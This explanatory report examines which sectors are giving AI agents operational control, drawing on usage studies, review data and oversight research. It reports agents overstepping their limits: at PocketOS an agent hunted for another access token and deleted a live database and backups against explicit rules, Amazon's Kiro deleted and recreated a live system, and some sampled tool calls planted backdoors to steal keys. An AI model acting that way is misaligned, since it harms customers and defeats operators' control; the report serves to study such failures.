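# Which sectors will hand AI agents real operational control first

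## What does it mean to give an AI agent operational control?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending orders or changing records. A chatbot that only explains how to reset a password is not an agent, but it becomes one if it is given access to the company's account system and can perform the reset itself. Organisations in software, finance, logistics, health care and electricity supply now have to decide how much an agent may do before a person reviews its work, and their answers differ considerably even when they use the same underlying model.

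Nobody has settled the definition, as Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), concedes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The wording above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI company's Claude models. It is practical because anyone with access to a system can look up which tools it has. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses a looser set of traits, including that a system can affect the world "with little to no human mediation". That trait makes independence part of the definition, which is awkward because independence varies from one organisation to the next.

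### Control and leverage

Operational control is the authority to change the state of a live system without a person approving each action. An agent can be highly capable without having it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a limited one run unattended on a narrow job. The paper gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, doing sums unsupervised in the background. That agent is highly autonomous but can do very little. IMDA likewise separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to proceed). Operational control requires some of both, so an agent that reads every file in a company overnight but cannot edit any of them does not have it.

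An agent's authority and skill are separate, so either can lag behind the other. Anthropic calls the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they have in practice "deployment overhang". It inferred this gap partly from the longest unattended runs of its coding agent, which lengthened smoothly instead of jumping whenever a better model came out, a pattern that growing trust among users would produce. The data cover one company's product in one line of work, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in a hospital or a control room.

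Consequential leverage is a different quantity: how much an agent's actions can change for people outside the organisation that deployed it. Control can come with hardly any leverage. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million single actions for autonomy and for risk, each from 1 to 10, and grouped similar actions together. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records for a user who had asked for them averaged only 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. (Risk is a rough stand-in for leverage, since it also takes in harm to the organisation itself.)

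A tool that only gives advice can have leverage without any control. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions. HART was not an agent and could not detain or release anyone, but its output helped determine what happened to people who had never agreed to its use.

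### From suggestion to after-the-fact review

Suppose a lorry with a chilled load is forty minutes from a distribution centre when the police close the road ahead. The haulier's AI agent has access to traffic data, the delivery schedule and the cab's navigation unit.

An agent that is only allowed to make suggestions shows a detour on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher decides, enters the new route and rings the driver. If the dispatcher is at lunch, the lorry waits in the queue.

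If the agent has permission to draft, it prepares the whole change, including a revised arrival time and a message to the warehouse, and holds it until the dispatcher presses "approve".

An agent that may act within limits sends the detour to the cab at once if it meets conditions the haulier set beforehand, such as adding no more than thirty minutes and avoiding bridges lower than the vehicle. The dispatcher sees the change and can cancel it. Anything outside the limits waits for a person to decide. IMDA's example of such a limit for deliveries is a route twice as long as the median.

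With full operational control, the agent sends the detour, rebooks the unloading bay and tells the customer without human supervision, and the transport manager reads the log the next morning.

Operational control begins when an agent moves from drafting to acting within limits. Before that step, the arrangement is usually called human in the loop, where a person must approve an action before it takes effect. After it, the arrangement is called human on the loop, where the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the term "constitutive" for a person in the loop, because the process yields nothing without them, and "corrective" for a person on the loop. One test is whether the process continues without the person. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) make the same distinction for critical infrastructure in *Resilience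 Meets Autonomy*.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this sort to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea machines remotely. Writers on AI agents now most often borrow the scale by Feng and colleagues, which has five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| What the agent may do | What the person does | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues | Operational control? |
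|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Decides and carries out the action | Operator | No |
| Draft | Approves each action before it takes effect | Collaborator or consultant | No |
| Act within limits | Watches, can stop the agent, approves exceptions | Approver | Yes, inside the limits |
| Act, with a log | Reads the log afterwards | Observer | Yes |

Feng and colleagues' user roles match the grades only loosely, because the roles describe how involved the user is in the whole task, whereas the grades depend on who must approve a change to a live system. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the work at any time, while a consultant gives preferences and feedback as the agent leads. An agent working with either would have operational control if it could alter live records between conversations. An "approver" is a user whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something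 consequential. This term is the most likely to mislead, because it suggests someone who signs off on everything. Even an observer keeps an emergency off-switch, and an observer who is watching and ready to use it is on the loop.

### When approval is only nominal

Approval is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill, authority or incentive to refuse. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated welfare debt notices, but many passed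 them without proper review because managers had set volume targets.

Expertise offers limited protection against AI errors. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside AI-generated ratings. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, regardless of their experience.

Agents add to this problem through the volume of their output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow plans, tool calls and reasoning that arrive faster than anyone can read them, and who press "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. The paper also discusses what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called in 1983 the irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice, and so is less prepared for the rare emergency that the operator must handle. One objection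 is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent waits for permission to act in the middle of a plan already running. Their evidence that oversight skills decay comes partly from self-reports and from older kinds of software, but the problem of volume doesn't depend on that evidence.

Nominal approval is hard to detect. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an action and how long they take, but a reviewer who never refuses may have stopped reading or may be supervising a very good agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, which would distinguish the two cases. Real errors that a reviewer catches are also informative. They are near misses, meaning errors that could have done harm but were caught or happened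 to do none.

British data protection law already makes this distinction. *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under that guidance, a person's involvement counts as meaningful only if they review the decision while it can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system and weigh the relevant data. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions for part of it. The European Data Protection Supervisor says organisations should presume a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. By that standard, an agent already has operational control if staff approve its every draft without scrutiny, even if written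 procedures say otherwise.

### Older automation that acts alone

For decades, machines have changed live systems without anyone's approval. A protection relay measures the current on a power line and trips a circuit breaker when the current passes a set value. A simple trading algorithm sends an order when prices meet a condition, and a conveyor controller diverts a parcel when the scanner reads a particular code. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for tasks that people are physically too slow to do, such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, provided that engineers have built in safeguards. Giving an AI agent operational control therefore involves more than letting it act without approval.

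Unlike the relay, an agent chooses its own steps. The engineer who wrote the relay's rule can state which readings will trip it, and can feed it test currents to check. An agent told to rescue a delivery schedule may query a database, message a driver and rewrite a booking, in an order that nobody specified. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a system designed to be flexible, and that most organisations can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly. A sector's long record of safe automation is therefore poor evidence that it is ready for agents.

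The boundary is blurred because some trading systems learn from data, and IMDA observes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy. Fixed rules also do not guarantee safety. An automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly and contributed to two fatal crashes. Still, fixed rules work well for limiting what an agent can do. IMDA advises organisations to block a forbidden tool in the software instead of only instructing the agent not to use it.

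### Reversibility and the four bottlenecks

Reversibility is whether anyone can undo a wrong action, how quickly and at what expense. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong hour, but it can't take back an email to an outside customer. Reversibility can also change by the minute. A dispatcher can easily cancel a bad detour until the lorry joins a motorway with no exit for thirty kilometres, and can't undo the loss once the chilled load has spoiled. A stop button therefore helps only if someone has time to press it before the harm is done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks for approval after an irreversible act.

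Even when an agent works well, and its mistakes are easy to undo, four bottlenecks can delay a grant of control.

Procurement means choosing, vetting and buying a system. A public hospital that wants an agent to schedule appointments may have to run a tender, examine the vendor's security and wait for next year's budget. IMDA adds demands specific to agents, such as logs of every tool call, and advises buyers to limit the agent to a narrower job if the vendor cannot meet them.

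Liability is the question of who pays for harm. If the rerouted lorry strikes a low bridge, the haulier, the agent's vendor, the map supplier and the model's developer can each blame another. Until a contract, an insurer or a court has settled who is liable, a cautious haulier will want a dispatcher to approve route changes.

Certification is formal proof to a regulator or standards body that a system is fit to operate. Sharma and Pursiainen note that under the EU's AI Act, a system that serves as a safety component in electricity supply must meet conformity requirements. Agents are hard to certify because they change so often. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would cap an agent's level of autonomy, and a new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate.

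Integration means connecting the agent to the systems it is supposed to run. The hard cases involve operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office information technology (IT). A warehouse agent may work out an excellent picking order but be unable to send it to a twenty-year-old conveyor controller that accepts no commands from the office network.

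### Why functions matter more than sectors

Whether a company has given an AI agent operational control can depend on the task, even within one department. Dayos, a business automation firm based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, with the employee who asked and without an engineer. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

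Sectors are even more mixed. A hospital can correct a wrong bill next month, but a wrong prescription may do harm within the hour, and different rules and software govern the two. Sharma and Pursiainen expect infrastructure operators to run several modes of oversight at once, depending on the function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) matches human decision points to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxes them as an agent proves reliable. Comparing jobs such as billing, dispatch and prescribing is more useful than calling health care cautious or logistics quick, because most of what decides the matter varies by job, including the possible errors and the chance of undoing them. The sector determines which regulators, insurers and ageing equipment surround those jobs.

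## Where do AI agents already act without approval of each step?

AI agents act without step-by-step approval mainly in software work, where many programmers let them edit files and run commands unattended. Other fields use agents but account for far fewer of the recorded actions. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, which drew on two data sets.

Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls on its public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or looking up a record. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link one call to the next, so it could study only individual actions, not whole jobs. To study whole jobs, it used sessions from Claude Code, its own coding agent, which it could follow from start to finish. Staff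 couldn't inspect the underlying data because of privacy limits, so Claude classified it, and Anthropic checked the results against internal data where possible.

### Less approval as users gain experience

Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of calls looked irreversible.

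People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

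Claude Code's usage data fit that explanation. At the time, the product required approval for every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed, or from being in the loop to being on the loop.

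That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder jobs that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says these users don't intervene much more often. In the 91% of turns without an intervention, nobody can tell from the logs whether the user was watching.

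Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to request approval or confirmation. These pauses are a useful safeguard, but they depend on the agent to judge when a person is needed, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

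### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they are given in practice. Part of its evidence is that the longest Claude Code turns (the top one in a thousand) grew steadily across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic also reports that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

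Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is the weakest part of the case. The five hours is the time a person would need, and an agent might finish the same job in twenty minutes, so Anthropic warns against comparing METR's figures directly with the length of a turn. The estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for a hospital or a bank.

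The steady lengthening of the longest turns may have causes besides growing trust, such as product improvements and more ambitious users. These turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as Claude Code's user base doubled. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promote much the same idea, and all three companies stand to earn more if customers let agents do more.

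### Which way the errors run

Besides covering only one provider, the data have flaws that push the results in different directions.

The 73% figure for human involvement is too high. Anthropic's manual check found that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, but was nearly always right when it found nobody involved. At least a quarter of the calls therefore probably had no human involvement. The share that a person approved is probably lower still than 73%, because being involved "in some way" doesn't necessarily mean approving the action. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

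Counting calls exaggerates software's role because it measures how busy agents are rather than how many organisations have handed control to them. A coding agent that makes 200 edits to fix one bug adds 200 calls to the total, whereas an agent that pays an invoice may add only one.

Simulated actions make high-risk use look more common than it is. One of the riskiest groups of calls, which scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, planted hidden backdoors to steal access keys. Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether Claude's financial trades went through. But its privacy filter has the opposite effect, because it drops any group of actions that comes from too few customers. If a single electricity company had connected Claude to its switching software, the published results would not show it.

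### Other ways of counting

Developers describe a more cautious use of agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 agent projects in depth and surveyed developers of 86 systems that were in production or on trial. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Several of the interviewed teams keep the agent away from the live system. One troubleshooting agent can only read data and file bug reports for engineers to review, and another recommends fixes that engineers then carry out, so neither has operational control. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, in an isolated sandbox where mistakes can't reach the real system.

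About 38% of the respondents surveyed by Pan and colleagues named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top obstacle, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. This seems to count against the view that procurement, liability, certification and integration are the main things holding agents back. However, every team in the sample had already reached at least a trial, so the survey would miss any project that a legal department or a regulator had stopped. Five teams did describe integration problems in interviews, saying that older systems and their security rules limited what the agent could do. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and AI events, and they present their percentages as a picture of practice in 2025, without claiming that they hold for agents in general.

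A third approach is to look at the tools agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads for tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. The other tools only read or analyse information. Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work, but Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions. A downloaded tool may have been installed only as a trial, and download counts don't show how often agents used a tool or whether anyone had to approve its use.

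Official business surveys cover far more of the economy but are much less specific. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, 19.8% of firms nationally and around 14% in retail had used AI of any kind in the previous two weeks. Rates were much higher in finance and in the information sector, which includes software publishers.

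| Source | What it counts | Software or technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of agents' tool calls | Nearly 50% | A few percent at most |
| Stein | Share of tool downloads | 90% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Pan and colleagues | Share of deployed systems (one system can serve several fields) | 48% | 44% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Share of each sector's firms that use any AI | 39.7% (information) | 33.9% (with insurance) |

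Finance looks marginal in the first two rows and almost level with technology in the last two. Both results can be true if banks run many agents that each take few actions, while a single programmer's agent makes hundreds of changes in an afternoon. Finance may also be overrepresented among Pan and colleagues' respondents, since several of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

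The Census figures have risen since May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's summary of the same survey, reports that 24.6% of all US businesses used AI by early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, widening its lead over the average from 0.8 to 3 percentage points. Transportation, agriculture and construction lag behind, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in "any business function". A firm that used AI only to draft emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

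Estimates of AI use depend as much on who is surveyed as on how the questions are worded. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI, several times the Census rate. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

None of these adoption rates distinguishes chatbots from agents, or agents that need approval from those that don't. The closest Census data are in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper in which 66% of the firms using AI said they used it only to augment workers' tasks. The most common uses were writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Hospitals or insurance companies could therefore have a high adoption rate while giving AI almost no operational control.

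### What changed during 2026

People began giving coding agents much larger jobs. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. An AI model estimated those durations from the wording of the requests, so the figures reflect what people asked for, not what Codex finished.

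Software tasks were still the most common in every group of users, although use was growing faster among people who aren't developers. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI ran one agent at a time. Inside the company, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in a week. Someone supervising five agents can hardly approve each step.

Agents are also increasingly used to operate software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent on operating software, such as deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The analysis excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial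 share of activity and where a person is least likely to be watching.

The biggest change came in August 2026, when Anthropic stopped making step-by-step approval the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

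Under the new default, called auto mode, a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code can go back to asking the user. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, although administrators at large companies would get a warning first.

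Ordinary users have gone from approving drafts to letting an agent act within limits enforced by software. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Some of this increase is an automatic result of removing the approval prompts. Even so, the increase is better evidence of a deployment overhang than the slow lengthening of the longest turns, because it suggests that a setting had been keeping runs short.

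Much of this freedom falls short of operational control, because a coding agent often works on a copy of the code that a person reviews before release. At Adobe, for example, an agent in auto mode builds and checks pricing pages for more than 90 countries, but engineers review the finished changes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

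### What usage counts leave out

Usage counts show where agents are busy and how quickly habits change, but they are a poor measure of control because control depends on what agents are allowed to do, and the counts record only what they did. If a grid operator gave an agent standing permission to open circuit breakers in an emergency, it would have handed over control that day, even if the agent didn't open one for years. If the agent ran on the operator's own servers, its actions would never appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records.

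Averages also obscure the rare actions that may matter most. About 8,000 calls in Anthropic's sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible. Most may have been routine, such as emailing a customer, but one wrong action on a live system can do more harm than thousands of bad edits to a draft. A person was involved in up to 73% of all calls, but that average doesn't show whether people were involved in those 8,000.

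Finding out who has given agents control would require a record of which live systems an agent can change and which changes need a person's approval. Stein's catalogue supplies part of this record, because a tool that can move money is visible as soon as it is published, before any agent has made a payment with it. A trial monitoring project with Britain's financial authorities has already included tracking these tools.

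## Why did software operations go first, and what has gone wrong?

Software teams gave agents control early because they face little delay from procurement, liability, certification and integration, and because they can undo most mistakes in code within minutes. Both advantages shrink when an agent moves from writing code to running live systems. Two widely reported failures, at Amazon and at a start-up called PocketOS, involved live systems.

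### Four low barriers

A software team can buy an agent without a tender. Microsoft, for example, sells Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes faults in services on the company's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) A team can start a 30-day trial online and connect the agent to its own systems (Microsoft, 2026).

Use can then grow without another purchasing decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set no limits on staff spending on AI coding tools. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Some large firms are stricter about the choice of tool. According to Gizmodo, Amazon steered its engineers towards its own coding agent, Kiro, and away from Claude Code and other outside products.

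Liability rarely delays software teams in giving agents control, because vendors' standard terms usually leave most losses with the customer. A team that breaks an internal tool mostly harms its own employer, which can accept that risk without negotiating. Failures can also harm outsiders who depend on the team's software, and they had no say in accepting the risk.

No regulator licenses programmers or approves ordinary business software before release, although software in aircraft and medical devices is an exception. Each company decides whether a second person must check a change, and it can drop that rule overnight.

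Integration is easy because programmers already work by typing. Code is text, ticket systems hold text, and cloud providers let customers create or delete a server with a short written command. A language model can produce all of these without new equipment. Integration is harder with old software. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones the rise was about 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason.

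### What testing and rollback can undo

Programmers can try out an agent's work before anyone depends on it. Automated tests check a change in minutes, and version control lets a team restore an earlier version of the code with one command. Mistakes are easy enough to undo that a team can find out how far to trust an agent by letting it make some.

Rollback restores a live service's code, but it doesn't restore lost data or undo the effects on users. If a faulty update deletes customer records, putting back the old code stops the deletions, but the team needs a separate backup to recover the records. If the update takes a booking site offline for an hour, rollback doesn't recover the bookings lost in that time. Testing is also limited, because a test copy seldom has the same data, traffic and access rights as the real system.

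### Twice the output, less human review

A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main copy. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year.

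| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI probably doesn't account for the whole doubling. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, and their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because developers chose when to start using the tools and the company was unusually keen on AI.

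Total review volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

While the company let software take over much of its reviewing, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

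That does not show that human review was unnecessary. Someone has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, and fewer people were looking. Reversals per developer also rose, though more slowly than total output. The study had no data on outages, undetected defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. Automated review expanded as human review shrank, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

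Developers may well have read some of the unreviewed third of changes after giving the task to an agent, because the study counted only reviews by people other than the author. Reviewers also still paid some attention to AI-labelled changes, taking about 20% longer over them than over others of similar size and leaving slightly more comments.

Human review has become less detailed at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on changes without it. The share of the latter group that received a formal human review held at about 80%, so anyone tracking only that share would have missed the decline in comments.

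Some of the remaining comments come from AI. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of developers used AI to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment autonomously. The paper's interviews suggest that the rising volume of code pushes teams towards AI review. If so, agents' own output is partly causing the loss of human review.

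### From writing code to running live systems

A coding agent gains operational control when it can deploy a new version to users, respond to an incident (a fault in a running service) or use an account with permission to change live systems. That permission matters most, because an agent that has it can deploy or delete things even if nobody gave it that job.

Incident response is a natural place to grant agents control, since faults occur at night and every minute of downtime costs money. Microsoft's agent is the largest reported case. Microsoft says that by August 2026 the agent covered more than 3,000 internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, though "processed" may only mean gathering evidence for an engineer. An earlier Microsoft post reported that the agent had handled 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months. In one product team, 89% of engineers' responses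 to its diagnoses were positive, but that figure doesn't show how well its repairs worked.

The time saved is less certain. In the earlier post, Microsoft reported saving 50,000 developer hours over the nine months. When it released the agent to all customers in March 2026, it gave the same number of incidents but claimed savings of over 20,000 hours a month. Either the savings grew steeply towards the end or Microsoft changed how it counted. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product, and neither shows how often the agent made a fault worse.

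Microsoft says customers choose how much control to give the agent, from recommendations that a person reviews to fully automated responses within set limits. Its February 2026 demonstration used the cautious end of that range, with an engineer contributing "just approval clicks". In one test, a web application could not reach its database because the database had stopped accepting connections from the public internet. The agent found the cause, reopened public access and added a firewall rule. In another test, it shut down runaway processes that were overloading a machine.

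The database repair shows why such a click can matter. Someone might have closed public access by mistake, or to keep intruders out. The application fails the same way in both cases, so an engineer who approves the repair only because it restores service could be undoing a security measure.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the AI coding tool Kiro fix a problem in a live system. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate" the system, and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The account comes from a Financial Times investigation. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

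Employees blamed the way Amazon had set up its agents. The Financial Times story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes them as saying that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but nobody did. The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving another Amazon tool, and one source called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

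Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI a coincidence and denied that a second event had affected AWS.

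Gizmodo answers that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made this one. That is fair, but one outage can't show whether agents make such errors more often than engineers do, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do.

Both sides describe an agent working with access rights that were too broad, and they disagree mainly about what to call the problem. Amazon called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but operational control depends on both access and autonomy. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which brought a second person back into the process.

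### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. In late April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the sequence:

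1. The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials.
2. It searched local files for another way in and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. The token had broad permissions. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database*, PocketOS had not realised that it allowed this kind of access.
4. The agent sent Railway a command to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

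The volume held the live database, and Railway's system erased the backups along with it. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway eventually recovered the data and added a delay before deletions take effect.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. Crane called this a confession. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. That caution is justified because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without a reliable record of the cause, but we don't need the agent's account to know that the deletion happened.

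PocketOS never meant to give its agent operational control, unlike a company that switches on automated incident response. The agent got that control from a token in a file, and only a written rule restricted what it could do. A token without deletion rights would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent guessed. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to step in, so Railway's delay on deletions is a better safeguard than a person watching.

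Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* points out that Railway's handling of backups made the agent's error much more damaging. The backups were deleted along with the original data, and backups stored that way offer little protection whether a person or an agent gives the command. PocketOS lost its usual means of rollback and had to rely on its supplier to recover the data.

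The start-up's accident did more visible harm to outsiders than Amazon's. Some of Crane's customers cannot operate without its software, whereas the AWS outage made spending reports unavailable in one region. A company's size is therefore a poor guide to how much its agents can affect outsiders.

### Agents inside AI laboratories

Among software companies, AI laboratories are where agents' work can have the widest effects, because other organisations build the laboratories' products into their own systems. An error in code that trains or tests a model could affect every bank, haulier or hospital that later uses the model. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. That figure alone is weak evidence of control, since a person may have specified the code, reviewed it or decided when to run it.

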